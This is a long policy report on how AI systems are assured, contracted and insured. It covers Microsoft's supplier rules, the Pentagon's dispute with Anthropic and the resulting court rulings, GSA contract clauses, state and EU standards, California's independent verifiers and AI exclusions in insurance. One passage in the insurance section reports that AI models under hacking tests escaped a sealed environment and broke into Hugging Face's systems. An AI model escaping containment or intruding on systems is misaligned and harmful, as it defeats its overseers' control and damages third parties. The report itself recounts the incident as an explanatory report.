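Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance Program* (SSPA) covers suppliers that work with personal data, Microsoft's confidential data or AI systems. Suppliers must show every year that they comply, and new ones cannot start work until they have done so. According to Schellman's *Microsoft’s SSPA Program Update* (2025), version 10 of the programme, which took effect on 23 September 2024, added requirements on AI and ISO/IEC 42001. The AI requirements are in Section K, which applies only to suppliers whose services to Microsoft involve AI systems.

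Microsoft's programme requires suppliers of AI systems to get an independent assessment as well as complete a form, according to a guide to version 11 by Drata, a compliance-software company. For AI in sensitive uses, the guide lists an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate among the accepted alternatives, so a voluntary certificate can help a supplier win work from Microsoft. The rules also change quickly. *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026), by Schellman, which sells such assessments, describes a version due on 30 March 2026 that cuts the number of requirements from 67 to 63, mostly by consolidating or refining those on AI.

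Microsoft's teams can hire a supplier only for the kinds of data processing that the supplier is approved to do. If a supplier changes what it does and fails to complete the new compliance tasks within 90 days, Microsoft marks it "Red" and may remove it from the system that pays its invoices.

Strict terms are hardest on small suppliers. CEPA says large companies can absorb the cost of meeting several overlapping standards, while small vendors may struggle to pay consultants and auditors. If enough buyers adopted terms like Microsoft's, some careful small firms could lose business to larger competitors that were no safer.

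### Where the bank's questions stop

Suppose the bank also asks whether anyone has tested the model underneath Larkfield's agent for skill at cyberattacks. Larkfield rents the model and has not run such tests, so it passes the question to the frontier developer. The developer sends a link to its published test results and a copy of its certificate, and Larkfield forwards both to the bank.

The bank can read these documents but cannot do much with them. Its contract is with Larkfield, so its right to audit covers Larkfield's settings and logs but not the developer's test records. It could ask Larkfield to promise that the developer's tests were sound, but Larkfield would then be liable for work it could not check, and might not have the money to pay if something went badly wrong.

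Larkfield could ask the developer for the same audit right that it gives the bank, but it has little bargaining power. A developer with 10,000 customers like Larkfield, each sending 320 questions, would have to answer 3.2 million questions. The developer could reasonably publish one set of documents for everyone, which is better than thousands of hurried replies, but the developer would then decide what the documents contain.

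The bank also has limited reasons to press. It wants to avoid false refunds, leaked account details and trouble with its own customers. If a criminal used the same model to attack a power grid, the bank would be no worse off for having bought Larkfield's agent, and its contract with Larkfield would offer no remedy. A bank that cared about this on principle could refuse to buy any product built on that model, but the developer would hardly notice losing one of Larkfield's customers.

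A customer that buys directly from the developer and spends hundreds of millions of dollars is in a much stronger position. The best-documented example is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

### The Pentagon asks for fewer limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

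In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two prohibitions. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

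Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that a promise to stay within the law offered too little protection because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

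The Pentagon mainly argued that the government should decide how to fight wars and that a supplier should have no veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He also said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful military uses.

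The evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a military operation was weak, though a commander would have good reason to worry about having to telephone a supplier during one. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts or shut the model down. Lin described the two prohibitions as "a purely contractual limit". If the Pentagon had accepted them and later broken them, Anthropic might never have found out.

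While the Pentagon tried to remove two limits that mainly protected other people, it insisted on the security and reliability that its own work required. It granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance only after 18 months of vetting, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested each new Claude model before approving it for operational use.

### Two laws and two rulings

On 27 August Lin struck down the first designation. The law behind it concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a revised contract, writing "I think we are very close here", which Lin found hard to reconcile with his description of Anthropic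 as hostile. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The second designation rested on a broader 2018 law, under which challenges go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September that court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority opinion, which read the law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. The question, the majority wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it could not alter a deployed model. The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not use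 old versions for ever.

The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She would have limited "manipulate" to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, which would exclude "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between agreeing to the Pentagon's demands and risking the same label.

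Henderson's warning matters for any developer that relies on contract terms to prevent misuse. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI from whomever it liked, and an ordinary customer who disliked Anthropic's terms could do the same. The designation went further because it also kept Claude out of other contractors' work for the Pentagon. Anthropic says this cost it billions of dollars in business, far more than the agreement was worth. Other developers that want government contracts now know what a refusal might cost, at least while the ruling stands.

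The ruling may not stand. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

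The Pentagon has been moving off Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. In June it announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*. Other parts of the government were less consistent. Lin's order cites April news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use Mythos Preview.

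### The lawful-use clause in civilian contracts

The "lawful use" language soon appeared in a proposal for civilian purchasing. On 6 March the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for federal agencies, released a draft clause for AI suppliers, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would have given the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The system "must not refuse" to produce an output or analysis because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", although the supplier would not have to retrain the model. A developer whose policy banned mass surveillance could not have relied on that policy to refuse a lawful request.

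The draft also drew on two April 2025 memos from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), one of which requires agencies to assess the impact of certain AI systems. Suppliers would have to provide the information for those assessments. In December 2025 OMB added guidance on transparency and documentation, following an order by Trump against "ideological biases" in the models that agencies buy. The draft clause accordingly required suppliers to make commercial efforts to keep their systems truthful and politically neutral.

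The draft offered the government much more evidence than a questionnaire would. The government could test the system at any time, in the form its staff used, with its own benchmarks. The supplier had to provide the tools for this, while the government could keep its tests secret, which would make them harder to game. Suppliers had to report security incidents within 72 hours and disclose within seven days any change that materially weakened safety guardrails affecting lawful use or the performance or truthfulness of outputs. If the system performed badly, the government could suspend its use.

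Suppliers objected to the draft. GSA postponed its plan to add the clause to its main purchasing schedule and extended the comment period to 3 April, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). In June it published a narrower version. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new text drops the "any lawful Government purpose" licence and limits the government to the purposes of each contract and the features suppliers sell commercially. Suppliers would not have to reveal model weights, source code or trade secrets. They would also get written notice and a chance to fix a breach of the neutrality rules before GSA could end the contract and charge them for removing the system. GSA accepted comments on the new version until early August.

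The June version also tries to solve the bank's problem with the supply chain. The March draft made the main contractor responsible for any AI provider it used. The June version defines four roles and requires the contractor to pass a separate set of duties to the company in each role. If Larkfield sold its agent to a federal agency, the frontier developer would be the "LLM Developer" and the cloud company that ran the model would be the "LLM System Operator". Larkfield, which configures the agent and delivers it to users, would fill the other two roles. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, note that the duties would apply to companies with no direct part in the government's contract.

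Larkfield would still have to persuade the frontier developer to accept those duties. Crowell & Moring advises contractors to check whether their existing agreements allow this or they need to renegotiate. A developer that wanted federal business might agree, and might then offer the same terms to Larkfield's other customers, including the bank.

The duties mostly protect the government as a customer. They cover who owns its data, whether a developer may train on that data, and whether the model gives truthful and neutral answers. The March draft did not mention a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. It let the government test models for "safety" and any other factor it chose, which could include both abilities, but it did not require any agency to run such tests or to reject a model that failed them.

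## How far these routes depended on law

The federal government could propose its own AI clause because it is a very large buyer. Supporters of private standards argue that certificates and audits can spread even when no government acts. Bologa, writing for CEPA, argues that while regulators write the law, "the market is already deciding what counts as safe".

No law made Larkfield get its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so the argument is partly right. But it leaves out a good deal of older law that applies without any new political decision about AI. The bank can hold Larkfield to its promises because courts enforce contracts, and state regulators review the exclusions that American insurers add to their policies.

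A certificate is more valuable if it also improves its holder's legal position. A statute can make following a standard a defence, a regulator can accept it as proof of compliance with the law, or a court can use the standard to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

### Defences in Texas and Colorado

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a chapter of the state's business code, includes a defence and took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans certain deliberate acts, such as developing AI meant to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. Victims cannot sue under it, but the attorney general can after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The penalty for a violation that cannot be fixed is $80,000 to $200,000.

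Under the statute, a company escapes liability if it finds the violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised AI risk management framework. ISO/IEC 42001 might qualify, though the statute neither names it nor requires a certificate. But a company that follows no framework gets the same protection if it finds the violation through its own testing or a customer's complaint, so the defence gives companies little extra reason to adopt a framework.

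The chapter also barely applies to the harms discussed so far. If Larkfield's agent gave fewer refunds to customers who write poor English, that effect alone would not prove an intent to discriminate. A frontier developer is not liable under the chapter when someone else uses its system in a prohibited way, whether or not the developer follows a framework.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act offered a much bigger reward for following a framework or standard. It required companies to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs and housing. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a company deploying AI could demonstrate reasonable care by running a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework. LawFuel describes ISO/IEC 42001 as an alternative.

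The act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law*, 2026). The state moved the start date from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's xAI then challenged the act as unconstitutional, and the federal government joined the case, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Enterprise DNA reports that a magistrate judge halted enforcement on 27 April.

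Colorado's two chambers passed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act by 57 votes to 6 and 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law requires companies to tell consumers about automated decisions and gives consumers certain rights. It drops the old Act's duty of reasonable care, compulsory risk management programme and defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it.

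Losing the defence did companies little harm, because the duty it applied to no longer exists. But a company that had adopted NIST's framework mainly because of Colorado's law lost the legal benefit before it could use it.

### Europe's harmonised standards

The European Union gives legal effect to some standards, known as harmonised standards. The Commission asks a recognised European standards body to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission described these steps in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

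A company that follows a harmonised standard gains a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence otherwise. The company may use another method, but it must then show that the method satisfies the law.

Suppose Larkfield starts selling software in Germany that ranks job applicants, a use that the AI Act treats as high-risk. Its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not give it a presumption of conformity, however strict the auditor had been, because the Commission has not published a reference to that standard under the Act. CEPA notes that ISO/IEC 42001 concerns the general management of AI, while the new European standard addresses specific legal duties. Because the Act exists to protect the health, safety and rights of other people, Larkfield cannot decide which risks are acceptable by its own appetite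 for risk, as it can under ISO/IEC 42001.

The new standard, EN 18286, covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. Prickett's *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime* links it to Article 17 of the Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite of standards. Larkfield could use it to show that its quality management complies, but would have to prove in other ways that the software meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data and accuracy.

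The other standards in the suite are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested the suite in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and by October 2026 they had finished only EN 18286.

The late standards helped delay the binding law itself. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement partly to the wait for these standards, which committees of technical experts write, and partly to slow preparations by national governments.

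Those unelected committees have considerable influence. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about the committees' work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Frontier developers have no harmonised standard to follow. The Act allows for standards on general-purpose models, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. The Commission instead points developers to a code of practice, which does not carry the presumption of conformity.

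### NIST's framework in American courts

American courts can give weight to a standard without legislation. The most likely candidate is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023 and later supplemented with a profile on generative AI.

The framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Larkfield could apply them to the risk that its agent serves customers who write poor English less well. To "map" the risk, it would identify who uses the agent and who might lose out. To "measure" it, it would compare refund rates for similar complaints written in good and poor English. To "manage" it, it might send unclear messages to a human. "Govern" covers the arrangements that support the other three functions, such as naming the manager who has to act on the results.

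Trout and colleagues expect American courts to look to this framework rather than to ISO/IEC 42001. They base this on cybersecurity, where courts rarely mention ISO/IEC 27001 when deciding what counts as reasonable and usually turn to another NIST framework. They think this is because courts and plaintiffs prefer free, public documents, ideally written by a US government body. Companies generally have to buy ISO standards.

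In a trial, the framework could help either side. A customer's lawyer could show the jury a test that NIST recommends and ask why Larkfield had skipped it. Larkfield could produce its test results and show that it had acted as a careful company would. Under the Hand formula, though, Larkfield could follow the framework and still lose.

The prediction may well be right, but it rests on an analogy with cybersecurity rather than on a body of AI cases. Courts also move slowly and can be unpredictable. Trout and colleagues point out that one ruling can change the duty of care for a whole class of companies overnight. Even this route depends partly on politics, since a government agency wrote the framework and a later administration could have it rewritten.

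### California's independent verifiers

Legislators who write a standard into law may pick a bad one, or one that soon goes out of date. Leaving the matter to judges means years of uncertainty. Trout and colleagues describe a compromise in which the government licenses private "independent verification organisations" (IVOs). Each IVO writes its own standard and audits products against it. The developer or deployer of a product that passes gets some legal protection. The government can revoke a careless IVO's licence.

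California's Senate Bill 813 began as an ambitious version of this idea. Under the 2025 draft, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have approved private certifiers for three years at a time. Applicants would have had to explain how they would deal with cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and models acting autonomously or escaping. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The law firm Pillsbury told clients that certification could become a "strategic asset".

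The presumption was meant to give developers a reason to volunteer for certification. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer faces a $100 million claim and has a 30% chance of losing. If the presumption cut that chance to 20%, certification would save the developer $10 million on average, so a $2 million audit would be worth paying for.

Supporters also liked the flexibility. The Alliance for Secure AI, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), argued that technical rules written into statute can become obsolete before they take effect, whereas an expert body can keep updating its rules. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, is also listed among the affiliations of Trout's co-authors.

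By July 2026 the bill proposed a seven-member state commission to set the standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could understand AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. The trade group TechNet warned of conflicting rules because Ohio and Connecticut had similar schemes under way. In a letter about a related bill, industry groups argued against requiring audits yet because the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent". The committee saw this as a reason to settle who may carry out audits.

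A legal shield also makes lenient auditing more harmful. If developers can choose among several IVOs, an IVO may attract business by being easy to satisfy, just as an ordinary auditor might. Someone harmed by a faulty product that such an IVO had approved would then also face a presumption that its developer had been careful.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, together with a second one that CIO Dive describes as creating a state registry of AI auditors. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is much weaker than the original. It drops the commission and gives an existing state agency until January 2028 to decide who qualifies as an IVO. No developer has to hire one. The final text also drops the presumption and makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome of a lawsuit. If an audit lowered the developer's chance of losing only from 30% to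 29%, the $2 million audit would save it $1 million on average, so the developer would need another reason to buy one.

The law also omits the earlier list of catastrophic risks. It requires the agency to consider whether an IVO can assess "the risks posed by an AI system or model", but does not specify which risks.

The final law is more specific about independence. An IVO may charge the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. This rule may not be enough to protect independence when IVOs assess frontier models, which are expensive to examine. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reproduces a news report that METR, a non-profit evaluator, used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate an incident at OpenAI. OpenAI supplied the credits for free. The law seems to permit such help if it comes without conditions,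 but the agency must also consider how an IVO manages conflicts of interest.

California legislators had repeatedly tried to make audits compulsory, but none of the requirements listed in the committee's analysis had become law by July 2026. Legislators removed them from several bills, including the one that became the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, and Newsom vetoed another bill. In Illinois, the legislature had passed a bill, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic, that would require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers. A draft bill in Congress would require such developers to hire a licensed IVO twice a year. Both bills would create demand for audits that customers like Larkfield's bank have little reason to request.

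### Did companies expect to be forced?

A company may seek a certificate voluntarily because it expects the law to require something similar soon. If that expectation explains most of the demand, the private routes depended on governments' willingness to legislate, even where no statute mentioned them.

The dates fit this explanation, but the companies might have moved just as fast without the AI Act. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and AWS, Google Cloud and Anthropic announced their certificates within six months. However, the standard was less than a year old when AWS announced its certificate, and Schellman, which certified AWS and Anthropic, had announced its accreditation only in September 2024.

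CEPA gives the opposite explanation, that a lack of clear public rules led companies such as Synthesia to seek ISO certification. But a company that sells to worried customers has reasons to describe its certification as voluntary.

If companies wanted certificates mainly because of the AI Act, applications should have fallen once its deadlines were postponed. Certifiers kept seeking accreditation through 2026, which suggests they still expected business, but many had applied long before the postponements. After Colorado's repeal, the compliance vendor GLACIS (2026) told readers that following NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 "remains sound practice", though a vendor would probably say so regardless of demand.

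No public data show how far demand for certification depended on the law. There is no official total of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so nobody can compare the numbers before and after the delays. Certifiers could help by publishing the number of applications they receive each month, with separate figures for companies that sell high-risk systems in Europe. If applications fell only in that group after the delays, that would suggest the law had driven its demand.

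## Unpriced AI risk in existing policies and the exclusions that followed

A company that causes harm with AI may already be insured for it, even if it never discussed AI with its insurer, because business policies usually cover broad kinds of loss. General liability insurance covers injuries to other people, damage to their property, and wrongs such as libel. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O), covers mistakes in a company's services, and directors and officers (D&O) insurance covers claims against its managers. If a policy neither includes nor excludes AI losses, the insurer may have to pay for them. This is called silent AI exposure. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) traces it through professional, public liability, cyber and D&O policies.

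The insurer has not charged for this risk. Suppose it covers 20,000 shops and bases their premiums on sales and past accidents. If chatbots add one $200,000 claim a year for every 1,000 shops, the insurer pays out an extra $4 million a year that its premiums were not set to cover.

The insurer may also not know how many of its customers depend on the same model. Trout and colleagues cite a figure that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, so one fault could bring claims from many policyholders at once. A single customer can also produce many claims. Lyons's *Arising Out of AI?* (2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line, which could pass thousands of defective items before anybody noticed.

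### The precedent of silent cyber

Insurers had the same problem with computer attacks. In 2017 a malicious program called NotPetya spread through company networks around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed on its property insurance, but its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded acts of war. About $1.4 billion was at stake. Merck won on appeal in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's Supreme Court was due to hear the case. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Gregory Allen uses the dispute as a warning about unclear wording in insurance policies.

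In July 2019 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, told its members to state in every policy whether they covered cyber losses, a requirement phased in from January 2020. By then a separate cyber insurance market had been growing for about twenty years, partly because American insurers had been removing digital losses from their general liability policies.

In December 2025, *Insurers expected to introduce GenAI liability exclusions* (Musselwhite, 2025) reported the view of analysts at Evercore ISI that insurers were excluding AI before they had suffered losses from it, whereas silent cyber cover had cost them money first. But by May 2026, the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey had pointed out that existing policies had already paid some AI claims.

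### Where the 90% figure comes from

Trout and colleagues write that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. They credit the number to a 2026 fact sheet from the insurance broker Aon, three of whose staff are among the report's co-authors. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* instead presented the number as a finding by AIUC.

The report does not explain how the figure was calculated or what it is a percentage of. It could be a share of policies, of maximum payouts or of expected losses, and these could be very different. The bibliography also gives 31 December 2025 as the date the fact sheet was consulted, three months before the date attached to the figure. The previous edition, Aon's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management in 2025* (2025), advised law firms, accountants and consultants on good practice, so the series is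 an unlikely place to find a measurement of the whole insurance market.

A high share is still plausible, because few policies expressly covered AI in March 2026 and the standard exclusions for general liability were only two months old. But according to a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market, quoted by CSIS, insurers collected little data on their customers' use of AI. Without that data, nobody could calculate the share precisely. PYMNTS adds that some people in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance, which AIUC sells.

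### The exclusions in order

In 2025, the American insurer W. R. Berkley introduced what it called an "absolute" AI exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary liability policies, the last of which cover claims about the management of benefit plans. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes its central phrase, "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity". The exclusion also applies to a company's public statements about AI and its failure to notice that material from someone else was AI-generated. Berkley defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations, a definition that, read literally, includes a spam filter.

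AIG and Great American also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI in late 2025. In its filing, AIG called generative AI a "wide-ranging technology" and predicted that claims would probably increase. The company said it had no current plans to use the exclusion.

The widest-reaching change came in January 2026. Many American insurers build their general liability policies on standard forms from Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office drafts them. Insurers had asked Verisk for a way to exclude generative AI, and it produced three optional forms:

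- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes libel.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from separate policies for products and completed work.

All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which Verisk defines as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. That definition probably leaves out the spam filter but includes Larkfield's refund agent. Trout and colleagues call it workable but note that it treats a chatbot that only responds to questions the same as an agent that moves money.

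On 23 April The Information reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the applicants and reports that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests. Allen counts more than 60 insurance groups that filed for exclusions, mostly using the Verisk forms. Other insurers, including CFC, were adding wording to cover AI expressly, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

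On 10 July Verisk confirmed it was working on exclusions for AI agents. Eleven days later OpenAI acknowledged that models it was testing for hacking skill had escaped from a sealed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review of the incident, written with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs, advised companies to check how their cyber and technology errors and omissions (E&O) policies define a "user". If the word means only an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what an agent does by itself.

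### Permission to exclude and actual exclusions

A commissioner's approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not put it into anyone's policy. The insurer normally adds it at renewal, when the customer can negotiate or look for another insurer. Suppose an insurer with 12,000 policies, renewing evenly through the year, receives approval at the end of March and adds the exclusion for one customer in five. By the end of December it has renewed 9,000 policies, and 1,800 of them, or 15% of the total, exclude AI. The 80% figure refers to requests, so it does not measure the share of policies that exclude AI.

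Evidence of exclusions in force is scarcer. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 generative AI exclusion "records" in force in August. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that the exclusion was on thousands of general liability policies. (ISO here is Verisk's Insurance Services Office, not the standards organisation.) If each record is one policy, the exclusions had reached a very small part of a market with millions of businesses, but the number of policies could be much larger if a record is a form that an insurer attaches to many policies.

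Two days after that article, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers were still silent on AI. The exclusions had therefore spread more slowly than the co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI insurance, predicted when he told Big "I" that 95% of insurers would "immediately" adopt the Verisk forms. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reported that Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, did not know in July 2026 how many insurers had adopted them.

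In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described AI exclusions spreading through general liability and E&O policies. Their overall extent is less clear. Allen points out that no institution has a national picture of what American businesses can and cannot insure, because each state's insurance commissioner sees only that state's filings.

A full count of exclusions would still miss some lost cover. The law firm Fenwick warns in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* that insurers can also narrow cover by changing a definition in the main policy or asking new questions on the application form. The firm considers cyber insurance the most stable source of cover for AI risks so far.

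### One injury under different wordings

Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot, built on a generative model, tells a customer that he can safely mix two cleaning products. The fumes damage his lungs, and he sues the shop for $300,000.

Under an unamended general liability policy, the insurer would probably pay for the shop's lawyers and any damages up to the policy's limit, because the customer suffered a bodily injury and the policy does not mention AI. But the lack of an AI exclusion does not guarantee payment. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend the company against thousands of claims about social media addiction.

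If the policy contains CG 40 47, the insurer can refuse coverage, and the shop must pay its own lawyers unless it can show that the exclusion does not apply. CG 40 48 would leave the injury covered, but it would matter if the chatbot had falsely told customers that a rival shop sold counterfeit tools.

Berkley's exclusion is not written for general liability policies, so it would not affect the shop's cover for the injury. But if investors sued the shop's directors for launching the chatbot without testing it, the D&O insurer could use the exclusion to refuse to defend them.

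The table adds a third kind of claim, from a customer who loses money because Larkfield's agent wrongly refuses a refund.

| Policy | Injured customer | Libelled rival | Wrongly refused refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability, unamended | Probably covered | Probably covered | Outside the policy |
| General liability with CG 40 47 | Excluded | Excluded | Outside the policy |
| General liability with CG 40 48 | Probably covered | Excluded | Outside the policy |
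| E&O with Berkley's exclusion | Excluded, and usually outside the policy anyway | Excluded | Excluded |

General liability insurance does not normally cover purely financial losses, so the Verisk forms remove no cover for Larkfield's most common type of error. Berkley's exclusion would remove the cover Larkfield is most likely to need. The same is true of a mistake like Air Canada's.

Many general liability policies cover injuries that happen during the policy year, even if the victim sues later. If the customer breathed the fumes in 2025 and sued in 2027, the shop would claim on its 2025 policy, which had no AI exclusion. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* adds that a policyholder could cite an exclusion added in 2026 as evidence that the insurer's earlier policies covered AI, since the insurer presumably would not have needed the exclusion otherwise. Insurers will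 therefore carry some silent exposure for years after they change their wording.

### The dispute over "arising out of"

An insurer can argue that an injury arises "out of" generative AI whenever AI played some part in causing it. A policyholder will answer that the exclusion should apply only when the claim clearly falls within it. In the case of the cleaning products, the insurer has the better argument because the customer followed the chatbot's advice.

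Suppose instead that the shop's manager used a chatbot to draw up the staff rota, and an employee on one of those shifts dropped a toolbox on a customer's foot. Without that rota, the employee might not have been at work, so on the broadest reading the injury arose out of AI, although an ordinary person would blame the employee.

Policyholder Pulse, which argues the policyholders' side, gives several reasons American courts might reject the broad reading. Courts interpret exclusions narrowly and against the insurer that wrote them. If any part of a lawsuit might be covered, the insurer generally has to defend all of it, so the shop would have a stronger case for coverage if the customer with damaged lungs also alleged that the bottle leaked. Courts may also refuse to let an exclusion "swallow" the cover the policyholder bought. This argument will get stronger as companies use AI for more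 of their ordinary work, because the broad reading would leave less of that work insured.

Allen argues that, under Berkley's phrase "actual or alleged", a claimant's lawyer could remove a company's cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. The criticism is fair, but most claimants have good reason not to mention AI, since an insured defendant is more likely to be able to pay. The injured customer's lawyer might write about the shop's "negligent safety advice" and leave out the chatbot.

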